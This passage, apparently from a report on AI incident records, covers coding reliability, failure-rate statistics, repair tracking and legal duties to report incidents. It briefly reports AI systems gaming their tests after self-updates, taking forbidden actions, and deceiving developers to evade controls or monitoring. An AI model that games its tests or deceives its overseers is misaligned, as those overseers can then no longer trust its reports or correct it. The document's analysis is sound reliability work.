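When Pittaras and McGregor introduced the GMF taxonomy in 2023, annotators had applied it to 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the AI Incident Database, which implies a total of about 330. The snapshot that Mengesha and colleagues used in 2026 contains 1,405 incidents. Annotators have now coded at least 68 incidents, the number with a known "generalization failure", but 68 is only about 5% of the snapshot. None of the database's other taxonomies covers every incident either.

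An incident without a GMF label is one that nobody has coded, so a chart of the labels covers only the incidents that somebody chose to code. The first 41 coded incidents all came from the database as it stood within months of ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about today's language models.

Pittaras and McGregor report that coding an incident takes three to five minutes when suitable labels exist, and 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator also has to write new ones. At the faster rate, one person could code all 1,405 incidents in 70 to 117 hours. But the snapshot has 6,787 reports, almost five per incident, which leaves about a minute for each report. That may be enough to identify a system's goal, but it is hardly enough to diagnose a technical cause. MIT's tracker uses a language model to code every incident, which helps only if the model codes them well.

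### Agreement and chance

The usual test of a coding scheme is to give two coders the same records and compare their choices. The coders must work separately, but in the Agent Incident Registry's second review, the reviewer could see the existing labels, so agreement there is weak evidence.

Two coders will agree on some records by luck, especially if both use one category most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

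κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected if each coder assigned categories at random but used each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 records describes a false statement. In both cases below they agree on 88 records.

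| | Each says "yes" 50 times | Each says "yes" 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 44 | 84 |
| Both say "no" | 44 | 4 |
| Only the first coder says "yes" | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second coder says "yes" | 6 | 6 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.76 | (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. When "yes" is so common, the coders could agree on 82 records without reading any of them. Of the 16 records that at least one coder marked "no", they agreed on only four. This level of agreement is probably adequate for counting false statements, but it is too low for studying the exceptions. A report on agreement should include the table as well as kappa, because kappa alone doesn't show which category was coded unreliably.

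A gap between raw agreement and kappa is common. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the two models closest to the human ratings matched them 79% of the time, but kappa between people and models was only 0.34 to 0.44.

Kappa also has a margin of error. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.89 for the first case and 0.04 to 0.62 for the second, so 100 records are too few to tell whether the coders in the second case agree well or hardly at all. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares how experts rank security risks with how often the risks appear in incidents, and reports a kappa of 0.20 with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval includes zero, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

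That comparison uses *weighted* kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. It would suit severity classes, where confusing "critical" with "degraded" matters less than confusing "critical" with "incipient", but not failure modes, which have no order. For more than two coders, researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa.

Many papers describe kappa using labels from a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.33 is "fair" and 0.76 is "substantial". These labels are only a convention, and whether 0.76 is good enough depends on the decision. It may be enough for choosing which repair to fund first, but perhaps not for comparing two suppliers whose failure counts differ by 5%.

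### How good is MAST's 0.88?

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, which is high for a list of fourteen failure modes. Three annotators separately labelled five runs of multi-agent systems, discussed their disagreements, and revised the definitions. They did this for three rounds, with new runs each time. The team also built an automatic annotator, a language model given the definitions and some worked examples, which reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

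Using new runs each time was good practice, because it tested whether the revised definitions worked on unfamiliar cases. But the annotators had spent hours settling their differences, and some of what they learned may not be in the written definitions. Someone working only from the definitions might agree with them less. Fifteen runs is also a small sample for fourteen modes, some of which would appear once or not at all, so the overall figure is weak evidence of agreement on the rare ones.

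Agreement between coders can be much lower on similar material. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged failures of agents that had to solve puzzles together. Fleiss' kappa was 0.398 on whether the agents had grounded their statements, for instance by confirming information before relying on it. The tasks and questions differ from MAST's, so the gap isn't evidence that one team was more careful, but a new operator probably shouldn't assume that its own coders will reach MAST's 0.88.

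### Twenty years of argument about HFACS

Aviation researchers have been testing coders for far longer. The US military has its own version of HFACS, with 147 detailed codes. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) studied how 123 naval aviators used this version to each code one of two real accidents. The aviators were training as safety officers and had received 25 hours of teaching on human factors and aviation medicine, including two hours of practice with the codes.

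The aviators agreed well on which codes did not apply and poorly on which did. In the aeroplane accident, only seven codes were chosen by at least half of them. O'Connor measured agreement on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (complete) and took 0.6 as acceptable. The best of the seven codes scored 0.29. In the helicopter accident, none of the ten most popular codes reached 0.6. Among the rejected codes, 72% reached it in the aeroplane accident and 88% in the helicopter accident.

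His threshold of 0.6 is strict, because for a yes-or-no choice it requires about 89% of the coders to give the same answer. "Checklist error", which 71% of the aviators chose, scored only 0.16. Averaging the scores across all 147 codes is a larger problem, because most codes are irrelevant to any one aeroplane accident, and coders who all reject the irrelevant ones will appear to agree even if they disagree about every cause. An AI schema with a long list of causes would have the same problem, so agreement should be reported separately for the codes that at least one coder used.

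O'Connor also compared the aviators with two experts, who had settled on 21 codes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on six of the 21 codes and nine of the 26. The count of six may be one too high, because two tables contradict each other. One shows that 89.6% of the aviators agreed with the experts that a code for risk assessment in programmes and policies applied, but the other shows no code in that group that most of them chose.

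Other studies had different results. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) found low consensus among both air traffic controllers and human factors specialists. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability, with better results when users had more training and kept to the original scheme. Wiegmann and Shappell, who wrote the review with Cohen, were assessing a system they had developed themselves.

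Burnham (2017), who worked at the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review had misread three of the papers, including O'Connor's, by relying on overall averages. By his count, five of the six papers that specifically examined agreement between coders had found HFACS unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because of this unreliability. In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argued that the military had added the 147 codes to the 19 categories that make up HFACS, and that he would have removed only the codes.

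Burnham seems right about the averages, and Shappell about the remedy. Broad categories are easier to agree on, though two of the three papers on the original scheme in Burnham's count were also unfavourable. Shappell also raised a problem that matters for AI records: some studies made coders find the causes in a long account before classifying them, so they could disagree at either step. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues separated the steps in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* by giving 125 safety professionals, who had just completed two-day workshops, a list of 95 causes to classify, five for each category. Shappell describes the resulting reliability as acceptable.

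That design tests the categories fairly, but it is easier than a real investigation because investigators don't receive a list of causes with five in each category. The shop could use both designs by first asking two coders to list the causes they see in a log, then giving both the same list to classify. If the coders differ only on the first task, they need better rules for reading logs, and more detailed definitions won't help.

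### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of records for little money, and several groups have compared such models with people since 2025. The most relevant test for incident databases comes from Mengesha and colleagues. Their software used Claude 3.5 Haiku, already an old model by 2026, to check whether each incident concerned the right subject and the right kind of harm. An incident that met both criteria counted as a full match. Three people checked a sample on injuries and damage from self-driving vehicles, and four checked one on chatbots and self-harm.

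| Average kappa | Person and person | Model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on full matches at least as well as people agreed with each other. It did much worse on whether a vehicle incident involved the right harm, but the combined figure doesn't show this. A database that publishes the separate fields should therefore test each of them.

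The researchers are rightly cautious about these figures. They ran only one model, and only once. One person's answers on chatbots matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspect that the labels had leaked. If the average of 0.81 includes that pair, the other three pairs average about 0.75, still above the human figure. The researchers also chose the sample to include groups of full, partial and negative matches. Kappa depends on how common a category is, and full matches are rare in the whole database, so kappa could be quite different there.

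*The Quiet Path* shows how easily a test can overstate a model's performance. Two researchers marked which workplace tasks had been exposed to AI in 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.89 between them. They settled their differences and compared the result with a language model's answers, which gave a kappa of 0.76. They then refined the prompt, ran it on the same 100 incidents and got 0.97. Some of that gain is probably real, but some may come from fitting the prompt to those incidents. Testing the new prompt on a second set of 100 incidents would have shown how much of the gain carried over to the rest.

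Models do worse when the codes are detailed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) tested how well several models could label whole debates between agents. The models could sometimes recognise a broad category, such as a failure to reach consensus, but struggled to find the turn where an error began or decide whether a later reply had repaired it. This resembles the aviators' difficulty with 147 codes, and it is a reason to let models choose among broad modes and leave the detailed causes to people.

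Two models can also give the same failure different codes. In an example from *MAESTRO* (2026), an agent asked to name a country replied that its tools couldn't determine it. One model coded this as an empty prediction and another as a wrong fact, which correspond to "task not done" and "false statement" in the illustrative list of failure modes. An apparent rise in false statements may therefore come from a change of coding model. Each record should include the coding model, its version and the prompt, and the operator should recode a fixed set of old records with the new model before switching.

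A model can code the same failure differently from one run to the next. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked models several times which step had caused a failure, and the answers varied about as much as those of human experts. This variation can help decide how closely to check a record. If a model gives the same code in ten runs out of ten, a spot check may be enough, but a split of six to four suggests that the evidence or the definitions are unclear and a person should review the record.

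Models can also help find errors in codes that people assigned. *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning* (2025) used them to flag road accidents whose written description didn't seem to fit the code. The best model agreed with one expert on 73% of the crashes under review, about as often as the two most consistent experts agreed with each other (74%). Flagging is safer than letting the model change the code, because a wrong flag takes up only a few minutes of someone's time.

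### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Coders can agree because they made the same mistake. If two people code the Replit case from the OECD's summary, both will mistakenly enter "permanent data loss", and kappa will be perfect. The same happens if the coding manual has a bad rule, such as entering "no harm" whenever a report doesn't mention any.

*Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) compared language models with human experts and with the codes already in road accident records. Three models of a similar design agreed with each other on 96% to 98% of cases, presumably because they had learned the same patterns in the text, but they agreed much less with the experts. Among the specialised models, the one that best matched the existing codes, at 83%, agreed least with the experts, with a kappa of 0.41.

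None of these groups can serve as the standard for the others. Individually, the experts matched the existing codes in 49% to 67% of cases, but this doesn't show that the codes were wrong, because the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.25. A model trained on human codes has the same weakness. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trains a language model to assign HFACS codes to US accident reports. If its training codes are as uncertain as the aviators' were, a high score may mean only that the model reproduces the coders' habits.

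Coders can disagree through no fault of their own. Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement as information, because coders tend to differ over incidents whose causes are unclear. That is reasonable, but they also plan to show new coders the labels that others have chosen. This would probably raise agreement without adding evidence, and would remove the information they want to use. Coders could instead see the other labels after entering their own.

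Checking whether a record is coded correctly requires comparing it with something more reliable than another coder's opinion. For failure modes, a senior coder can check the assigned mode against the full log and the policy in force on that date. For causes, an operator can take closed records whose causes were tested by experiment, give coders only the evidence from the first day, and measure how often they identify the tested cause or correctly enter "unknown". Mixing a few of these records into the normal work each month would also show whether coders are starting to depart from the definitions.

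Reviewers should check a random sample of the records a model has coded, because checking only those it flags as doubtful would miss its confident mistakes. The sample should also include extra records from each rare mode, because a model can be accurate overall and still code a rare mode badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records describe forbidden actions, and a model finds 40 of them but wrongly adds 19 others. It has coded 97% of the records correctly, but it reports 59 forbidden actions instead of 50, and almost a third of them are something else.

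## Turning records into failure rates and repairs

Well-coded records show how many failures people found, but not how often the system fails. Suppose the shop records six false answers from its chatbot in March and nine in December. If the chatbot handled 200,000 tasks in March and 600,000 in December, its recorded failure rate halved, from 3.0 to 1.5 per 100,000 tasks. Comparing only the counts would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had got worse.

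### Estimating a rate and its uncertainty

The estimated failure rate is the number of failures n divided by the exposure T:

rate = n / T

For March this is 6 / 200,000, or 3.0 per 100,000 tasks. Six is a small number, though, and a chatbot with the same true rate could easily have had four failures or nine. The usual 90% interval uses the chi-square distribution, which most spreadsheet programs can calculate:

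lower limit = χ²(0.05; 2n) / 2T

upper limit = χ²(0.95; 2n + 2) / 2T

With six failures, the chi-square values are 5.23 (12 degrees of freedom) and 23.68 (14 degrees of freedom). Dividing each by 400,000 gives an interval of about 1.3 to 5.9 per 100,000 tasks. There would be a 5% chance of six or more failures if the true rate were at the lower limit, and of six or fewer if it were at the upper limit. The interval includes the December estimate of 1.5, so the shop can't yet be sure that its chatbot improved. Sixty failures in two million tasks would give the same rate with a much narrower interval, about 2.4 to 3.7.

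The formula also works when nobody has recorded a failure. The estimate is then zero, but after 200,000 tasks the upper limit is still 1.5 failures per 100,000 tasks. A supplier that advertises "no failures" should therefore also state the exposure.

Engineers calculate the reliability of safety equipment in the same way. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) lists failure rates from Norwegian oil and gas facilities. One entry covers 40 level transmitters, sensors that measure how full a tank is. In 2.2 million hours of operation, they had six dangerous failures that their self-tests missed, which gives a rate of 2.7 per million hours, with an interval of 1.2 to 5.4.

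### When the rate changes or failures come together

The interval is valid only if failures occur independently and at a constant rate, which statisticians call a homogeneous Poisson process. Roltsch (2024) writes that testers of repairable systems "expediently assume" this in a type of test that government and industry have used for 50 years.

A chatbot's failure rate can change suddenly. Suppose that one of the six failures in March came in the first 180,000 tasks, and the other five came in the last 20,000, after a model update. The rate would be about 0.6 per 100,000 tasks before the update and 25 after it. The average of 3.0 describes neither version, and the current rate is far above the upper limit of 5.9.

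Combining different sites causes a similar problem. Across all the level transmitters that Ottermo and colleagues studied, the failure rate was 1.9 per million hours, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.4. But one facility had a rate of 1.1 and another 5.3, both outside that interval. The interval is narrow because the total exposure is large. It covers only the uncertainty in the average, so the rate at the next facility could fall outside it. A supplier that pools data from two hundred shops would have the same problem, so it should also publish the spread between shops.

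Independence is probably the harder assumption to defend for AI. If all six false answers in March came from one old page on one afternoon, the shop had one event with six failures. If we assume every such event brings six failures, applying the formula to one event widens the interval from 1.3–5.9 to about 0.2–14 per 100,000.

Ottermo and colleagues distinguish random hardware failures, which result from wear, from *systematic* failures, which have a specific cause such as a design error and disappear when somebody corrects it. They class software failures as systematic and treat all systematic failures as dependent. Nearly all chatbot failures would also be systematic.

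Dependence matters most when one component is supposed to catch another's errors. For level transmitters, the handbook assumes that 10% of one unit's failures also affect its backup. Suppose one AI agent checks another and each goes wrong on 1% of tasks. Both would go wrong on one task in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on about one in 1,000 under the 10% assumption. The true figure could be higher, since agents built on the same model often failed together in experiments cited by Pan and colleagues.

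### Did the self-driving cars improve?

The best public example of AI failure rates comes from California, which requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report *disengagements*. These are exits from autonomous mode initiated by the system or the human driver, and most are not crashes. The state also publishes each vehicle's monthly mileage, so analysts can use miles as the exposure when calculating failure rates.

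Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. For each manufacturer they fitted the model

expected disengagements in month t = miles × e^(a + bt)

Here a sets the starting rate, and the slope b shows how the rate per mile changes from month to month. A negative slope means improvement.

| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope b | Standard error | Monthly change |
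|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times the rate. The rates are only a rough guide to which cars were better, since the companies may have tested on different roads and their drivers may have differed in how quickly they took over.

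The standard errors in the table allow for *overdispersion*, meaning that the monthly counts vary more than a Poisson process would. The researchers measured it by dividing each month's squared difference between observed and expected disengagements by the expected number, then dividing the sum over all months by the degrees of freedom. A result near 1 means no extra variation. Waymo's was 2.03, so its standard error must be multiplied by the square root of 2.03, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016.

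Waymo seemed to be improving slightly before this correction, but after it Pan and colleagues cannot distinguish the slope from zero, and they recommend continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress. The evidence was already borderline, since the 95% interval only just includes zero even with the smaller, uncorrected standard error. The corrected interval runs from a fall of about 70% over the two years to a rise of about 27%. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the correction.

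An earlier study of the same data reached a different conclusion about Waymo. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes this study, in which Jie Min and others modelled each vehicle separately and found improvement for both Waymo and Cruise. Their model uses more detail than monthly totals and allows the trend to curve, but it is also a Poisson model, so it may understate the uncertainty if disengagements cluster. Yili Hong is an author of both studies, which makes a misreading of the data less likely in the later one. It seems safest to treat Waymo's improvement as possible but unproven.

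Pan and colleagues point out that the monthly totals hide differences between vehicles, and that the correction allows for extra variation without explaining it. Disengagement records also omit any dangerous behaviour that a driver failed to stop. The data are about seven years old, so they are more useful as a model for record-keeping than as evidence about today's cars.

### Choosing an exposure unit

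Miles are a suitable unit for a car's failure rate because the car can fail on any mile. Calendar time suits a chatbot less well, because it includes nights when nobody uses the chatbot and it can't give a false answer. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests replacing calendar time with use cycles for AI systems generally, and with the number of calls for an algorithm. For agents, Pan and colleagues propose task-hours or tool calls.

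The best unit depends on the failure mode:

| Failure mode | Suitable exposure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Requests, or hours for a complete outage | Users stop sending requests when the system is down |
| False statement | Answers that somebody checked | Answers on other subjects dilute the rate |
| Forbidden action | Tasks in which the system could act | Tool calls can give a different ranking |
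| Does not stop | Tasks started | A runaway task adds hours, which lowers a rate per hour |

The failure rate can vary more with the subject of the question than with anything else. If 4,000 of the shop's 200,000 tasks in March concerned refunds, and all six failures involved false refund rules, the rate for refund questions is 150 per 100,000. The overall rate of 3.0 per 100,000 is correct, but it would mislead a customer who wants to return something.

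Failures and exposure must also cover the same tasks. If employees checked a random 10% of the answers and found six false ones, the exposure is the 20,000 checked answers, not all 200,000. When failures come from complaints, nobody knows how many answers customers checked, so the result is only a rate of reported failures.

Measuring an agent's failures per task or per tool call can change which of two agents has the lower failure rate. Suppose two agents each complete 10,000 tasks. One makes 10 tool calls per task and takes 10 forbidden actions in total, while the other makes 50 calls per task and takes 20. The second agent takes twice as many forbidden actions per task but only 40% as many per call. The rate per task seems better for most purposes, because users ask for tasks and an agent can lower its rate per call by making unnecessary calls, but a security team may want both rates.

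Anyone publishing a failure rate should state its unit, the counting rules and the configurations it covers. Pan and colleagues similarly want incident rates tied to a specific version of the measurement rules, not treated as a property of the model.

### Who holds the data

The shop can count its chatbot's tasks, and the model's supplier can count the calls from all its customers, but outsiders usually can't count either. Zheng and colleagues explain that industrial reliability data are often proprietary and sensitive, that developers tend to put accuracy and speed before reliability, and that universities rarely have comparable test facilities. California's disengagement data are an exception because the state requires reports of both disengagements and mileage.

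The failure rate a supplier reports may also leave out many failures that occur in use. Ottermo and colleagues report that manufacturers' figures for safety equipment tend to exclude failures caused by installation and operation, so they often differ from field data. A model supplier's tests likewise can't cover the old page in the shop's collection.

Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR, a free public GitHub repository of reliability data. It includes the Californian disengagements and collisions, tests of image classifiers under attack, errors injected into the object-detection software of a simulated car, and a cleaned set of early records from the AI Incident Database. Each dataset has its own folder and a file that explains its source and variables. Pan and colleagues note that the repository has no data on agents that use language models.

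The layout of the disengagement data is worth copying. One file lists the events, another gives each vehicle's monthly mileage, and a third gives the length of each month. Vehicle identification numbers link the first two. The collision data are less useful because they identify only the manufacturer, so nobody can match a collision to the mileage of the car involved. An operator of AI systems could keep a similar exposure file with one row for each configuration and day, including days without failures. This file takes little effort to keep if the software counts tasks automatically, but it is often impossible to reconstruct after the logs are gone.

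### What records show without exposure

Records without exposure data can still reveal causes and suggest tests. Zheng and colleagues consider AI incident data useful for identifying causes but not for estimating the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and some incidents go unreported. The Agent Incident Registry has the same gap.

Hong and colleagues examined 126 incidents from the AI Incident Database and linked 72 of them to reliability. Twenty-nine of those 72 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. Like the registry's share of realized harm, this percentage describes the reported cases, not AI failures in general.

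Comparing how often two kinds of failure occur in the same tasks doesn't require knowing the number of tasks, because it cancels out of the ratio. If a chatbot has 60 recorded false statements and 6 unusable outputs, false statements are ten times as common, provided people notice both kinds equally well. People probably notice a larger share of the unusable outputs, because these are obvious and false statements often aren't, so the true ratio may be higher.

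An outsider can sometimes estimate a range for the exposure. If a company says its assistant handles between one and three million tasks a month, 30 failures in a month imply a rate of 1 to 3 per 100,000 tasks, before allowing for chance and missed failures. This estimate is imprecise, but it may be enough to disprove a claim of one failure in ten million tasks.

### From failure to repair

Engineers use records to reduce failures through a process called FRACAS (*failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*). Somebody reports a failure, an investigator looks for the cause, and an engineer makes a change. The team then checks whether the change worked and repeats the process for any further failure. Pan and colleagues apply this method to AI and treat any change to software or policy as a repair, including retraining a model, rewriting a prompt or narrowing a permission.

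The shop might start with a temporary measure, such as sending all refund questions to staff. That protects customers but leaves the old page in place. Once the engineer traces the false answer to the page, she removes it, and the shop assigns someone to remove old pages. Each of these actions needs its own entry, linked to the cause it addresses.

Pan and colleagues would compare the failure rate before and after the repair, but this takes more tasks than people tend to expect. Suppose the chatbot had six failures in 200,000 tasks before the repair and none in the next 50,000. If the repair had done nothing, each failure would have had an 80% chance of coming before it, so the chance of all six doing so is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The shop would need about 130,000 tasks without a failure after the repair to bring that chance below 5%.

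AI systems are easier to test than pumps because engineers can run many tests in a short time, which Pan and colleagues call use-rate acceleration. The shop can put the same hundred refund questions to the old and new configurations and have the answers within minutes. The test shows whether the page mattered for those questions, but customers may word theirs differently, so the shop still needs the failure rate in actual use.

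A comparison over time can also make a repair look effective when the improvement would have happened anyway. If the shop makes repairs only after unusually bad months, the following month will often be better by chance. The rate of reported failures can fall because customers have stopped complaining. Running the old and new configurations side by side on randomly chosen tasks avoids most of these problems, but it would be wrong to keep giving some customers a version known to be harmful.

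A repair can create new failures. If the engineer adds "never state a return period" to the prompt, the false refund rules will disappear, but the chatbot will refuse questions it should answer. The shop therefore has to compare all failure modes, not just the one it repaired. Similarly, narrowing a permission may prevent the agent from finishing legitimate tasks.

Retraining needs the widest tests because it can change any answer. An experiment in DR-AIR shows what a good record of retraining might contain. Researchers attacked an image classifier with slightly altered pictures, retrained it on some of them and repeated this for about 30 rounds. In each round, they recorded the number of errors, the strength of the attacks and the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell under attack and then recovered. But the attacks came from only two methods, so the recovery doesn't show that the classifier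 could resist a third.

Systems that change themselves make this harder. Pan and colleagues warn that a system's self-updates can weaken its earlier abilities, and that a higher test score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test. They recommend independent tests of each update and human approval for the important ones.

### Codes for corrective actions

Codes for repairs would help an operator find out what others did about the same cause of failure. The largest source, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), covers 9,705 news articles from three collections of AI incidents. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the responses mentioned in each article, and it found some in about 6,900 articles. They then extended an MIT taxonomy of measures against AI risks from 23 subcategories to 32.

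The new subcategories cover responses missing from the policy documents behind the original taxonomy, such as withdrawing a product, suing a company or denying responsibility. Popchanovska and colleagues describe the extension as a 67% increase in coverage, which is the ratio of 9,629 new labels to the 14,365 that fitted the old subcategories. The number of subcategories rose by 39%.

The table matches some of the categories to ways the shop could respond. The matches are approximate, partly because the study defines only the categories it added.

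| Response | Closest category | Does it repair the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the old page | Data governance | Yes |
| Rewrite the prompt | No clear match | Yes |
| Retrain the model | Model alignment | Yes |
| Remove the power to pay refunds | System and feature restrictions | Yes, by removing a function |
| Stop using the chatbot in one country | Usage and access limitations | No, but it limits the exposure |
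| Find out why the page was still there | Incident investigation | No, but it may lead to a repair |
| Pay the customer | Financial and compensation remedies | No |
| Deny responsibility | Denial and defensive-based actions | No |

An operator's schema should therefore record changes to the system in one field and compensation, legal action and public statements in another. It also needs finer codes for technical repairs than the taxonomy provides, with separate values for prompts, models, documents, tools and permissions. If these match the component codes in the cause fields, an analyst can see, for example, how often operators responded to a retrieval fault by changing the prompt.

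News articles can't show which responses work, despite the study's title. One article in the collection yielded nine responses by YouTube to disturbing videos in its app for children, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and a promise to have thousands of people flag content. According to its headline, the app is "STILL showing disturbing videos". An article normally appears soon after an incident, seldom gives the exposure before or after a change, and may report a company's plans as finished work. The roughly 2,800 articles without a response don't show that nobody acted, because quiet repairs rarely make the news.

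The counts of responses also depend on press coverage because they are based on articles, not incidents, so a response to a famous failure can be counted many times. The researchers checked 300 classified texts by hand and found that different prompts changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%. The totals are therefore fairly stable, but individual labels could still be wrong.

The Air Canada case shows why a repair needs its own evidence. Popchanovska and colleagues state that the airline suspended its chatbot completely, but the tribunal's decision mentions only that the airline noted the issue for an update. A coder should enter the suspension as "reported", with the date and the source. Even a confirmed suspension would prove only that the chatbot stopped giving advice, not that anyone corrected the error.

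A repair record can keep these distinctions in a few fields. In this example, the shop removed the page on 20 May:

| Field | Entry for the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Temporary measure | Staff answered refund questions for two days |
| Cause addressed | Replaced page still in the collection |
| Corrective action | Documents: page removed |
| Configurations | Policy pages of 3 May, then of 20 May |
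| Result in tests | 41 of 100 answers false before, none of 100 after |
| Other failure modes | No increase in unneeded refusals in the same tests |
| Result in use | No failures in 50,000 tasks |
| Status | Tested, but not yet confirmed in use |

A repair's status can be "planned", "applied", "tested", "confirmed in use", "ineffective" or "withdrawn". Recording ineffective repairs helps the next engineer avoid trying them again, and a withdrawn repair may explain why an old failure has returned. In the shop's case, the status should stay at "tested" until the system has handled about 130,000 tasks without another false refund rule.

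## Reporting to authorities and sharing records

The shop doesn't have to report its false refund rule under any of the main laws on AI incidents. Those laws cover rarer and more serious events, and most of the duties apply to developers. A company that does have to report may need to file several forms for one event, each with its own deadline and wording. It can fill in all of them from one internal record if that record keeps the facts in separate fields.

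### Four duties to report

The EU's AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*, which are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The provider, normally the company that sells the system under its own name, must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it (European Commission, *Article 73*, online copy as of 27 July 2026). The final deadline is counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A record therefore needs the date each of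 them became aware, because an employer using the system may notice a biased ranking weeks before it tells the provider.

Article 55(1)(c) places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models. These providers must notify the Commission's AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

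California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models and, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, share one definition of a *critical safety incident*. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so the record of a test should state what the test was meant to elicit.

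| Duty | Deadline | Causal information | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, high-risk systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | A reasonably likely link, then an investigation | Probably no effect until December 2027 |
| Article 55(1)(c), general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis | In force |
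| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None specified | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | None specified | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the RAISE deadline when she signed the act in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date.

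### Did the Omnibus delay Article 73?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changes Articles 72 and 75 but not Article 73. Under a new paragraph in Article 75, some reports go to the AI Office instead of national authorities, for example when one company developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it.

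It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these dates are for the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's original general start date.

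But the Omnibus postponed the rules in Section 1 of Chapter III that determine which systems are high-risk. Until they apply, Article 73 seems to cover no systems. Pinsent Masons, writing when the EU institutions had only a provisional agreement, also listed incident reporting among the delayed rules. The Omnibus therefore probably delayed the reporting duty in practice without changing its text, although an authority could read the law differently. The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models, including reporting, kept their original timetable.

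Even after those dates, Article 73 won't cover every serious incident with a high-risk system. For medical devices, it requires reports of fundamental-rights breaches only, so the X-ray software that missed a case of pneumonia would come under the medical-device rules. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar limit for financial companies, which already report major computer incidents under another EU law. An internal record should list every law that might apply, and record when each was checked and whether it applied.

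### What the forms ask for

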